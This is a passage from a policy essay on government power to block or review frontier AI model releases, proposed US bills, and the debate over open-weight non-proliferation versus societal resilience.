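The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got a commitment to more safeguards in return.

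The episode shows that a government can stop public access to a closed model within a day, which nobody could have done if the weights had been published. But this power gives developers an awkward incentive to publish weights, because keeping control of a model exposes them to a government shutdown. Customers who fear another shutdown also have a new reason to prefer open models.

Since then the administration has set up a framework for reviewing new models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) complained in October that the government had not released the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. An unpublished rule is a poor basis for a norm, because other countries and companies can't tell what they would be agreeing to.

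### What Congress might do

By early December members of Congress had proposed several ways to stop the release of a dangerous model. The table is based mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues and on *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

| Proposal | Power over release | Who would test models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators working inside the companies | House discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
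| **MONITOR Act** | No advanced model could come out without approval | Independent organisations | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| **Senate negotiators' draft** | The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge this in court | Negotiators still disagreed in September | No published text as of mid-September |

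The power to block an open model matters only before publication. The SAFE draft would intervene earliest: government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections.

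The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Since developers can't stop such actions by models they have openly released, liability might discourage open release even where the government had not blocked it. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. On AISI's figures, open models would match today's closed ones well before then.

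The Senate draft, by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. All three keep their best models closed, so the draft may have little effect on open release unless the final text covers more developers.

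Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which sets a higher bar for blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The word "imminent" would be a problem for open models, because an attack may still be months away when a developer publishes the weights, and by the time it is imminent, blocking the release would achieve nothing. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July 2026 House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That power would also be far more useful against models on a developer's servers than against copies around the world.

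Opponents of restrictions fear that users would switch to Chinese models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably do nothing to slow China and would spread Chinese models around the world. A Lawfare article rejects the broader idea that the United States stays ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

These are good reasons not to ban American open models, but weaker reasons not to test them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, yet argues that open models should face the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones. If most open models passed the tests, few users would have to find another model. A Chinese model that would fail is a harder case. The United States could forbid American companies to host it, which would make it less convenient for American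 users, but an attacker who had a copy could still run it.

### Does restraint only buy time?

If someone will eventually publish every dangerous capability, restraint can only delay publication, but that delay can still be very valuable. Suppose three developers could match a dangerous closed model after 5, 7 and 10 months. Without a norm, the first would publish after 5 months. If the first two each have a 95% chance of keeping the norm and the third ignores it, the norm is certain to fail eventually, but the average wait rises to about 9.6 months, nearly twice as long.

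In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued that non-proliferation was the wrong approach to AI misuse. The first model with a new capability is expensive, so few people have it. As costs fall, smaller companies and eventually individuals can get it too. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor more and more people as the computing power required fell. Toner calls the time before a capability spreads widely an "adaptation buffer" and would rather use it to prepare.

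Anthropic attempted this with its first Mythos model, initially giving access only to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair holes in software. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce, and brittle because it relies so heavily on a few companies never making a mistake. They say that limiting powerful models to those companies would also leave everyone else dependent on them and give defenders fewer tools. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm no matter who has the technology.

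Many of these defences belong outside the model. A model can't detect whether a persuasive email it writes will be used for marketing or for stealing passwords. An email service can check the sender and the link, whichever model wrote the message.

A few months is long enough to prepare some defences, but they only work if people use them. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had secretly exploited. A month later an anonymous group published the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May attackers, whom the United States later identified as North Korean, used the tool to spread the WannaCry program, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The patch was free and had been available for two months, but many organisations had not installed it. AI may help people find and fix flaws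 much faster, but it cannot easily speed up the replacement of old hospital equipment.

Defences against biological threats can take longer to build. Pfizer and BioNTech took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus to an authorised vaccine, which was extraordinarily fast. That is still longer than any lag AISI has measured, although AISI's figures are for hacking. Defenders also can't start on a vaccine until they know which pathogen to expect. They could use a buffer to tighten screening of DNA orders or stockpile masks if the rules and funding were already in place.

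*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for non-proliferation because some AI capabilities help attackers far more than defenders. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. A terrorist needs to succeed only once with an engineered virus, while a government has to protect everyone, and essential systems such as power grids are slow to repair. If no realistic amount of preparation would be enough, making such a capability widely available means accepting the attacks that follow.

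They propose to track advanced chips much as governments track uranium, protect weights from theft and build safeguards into models. They also expect rival powers to cooperate, because neither the United States nor China would gain from terrorists having such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against nuclear proliferation during the Cold War for a similar reason.

The comparison with uranium works for chips but much less well for model weights, because smugglers have to move every chip, while people around the world can copy a single leaked file. Non-proliferation also requires China to restrain its developers of open models, and a shared fear of terrorism may not outweigh what China gains from open release. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that governments should not rely on keeping capabilities scarce.

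Restraint is still useful even with resilience. A delay of several months helps against hacking if defenders install the repairs. The case for withholding a model altogether is stronger for biological weapons, because fewer people can attempt an attack while the model is unreleased. If an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding in any month after a release, a year's delay prevents about an 11% chance of a catastrophe during that year, even if nobody uses the time to prepare.
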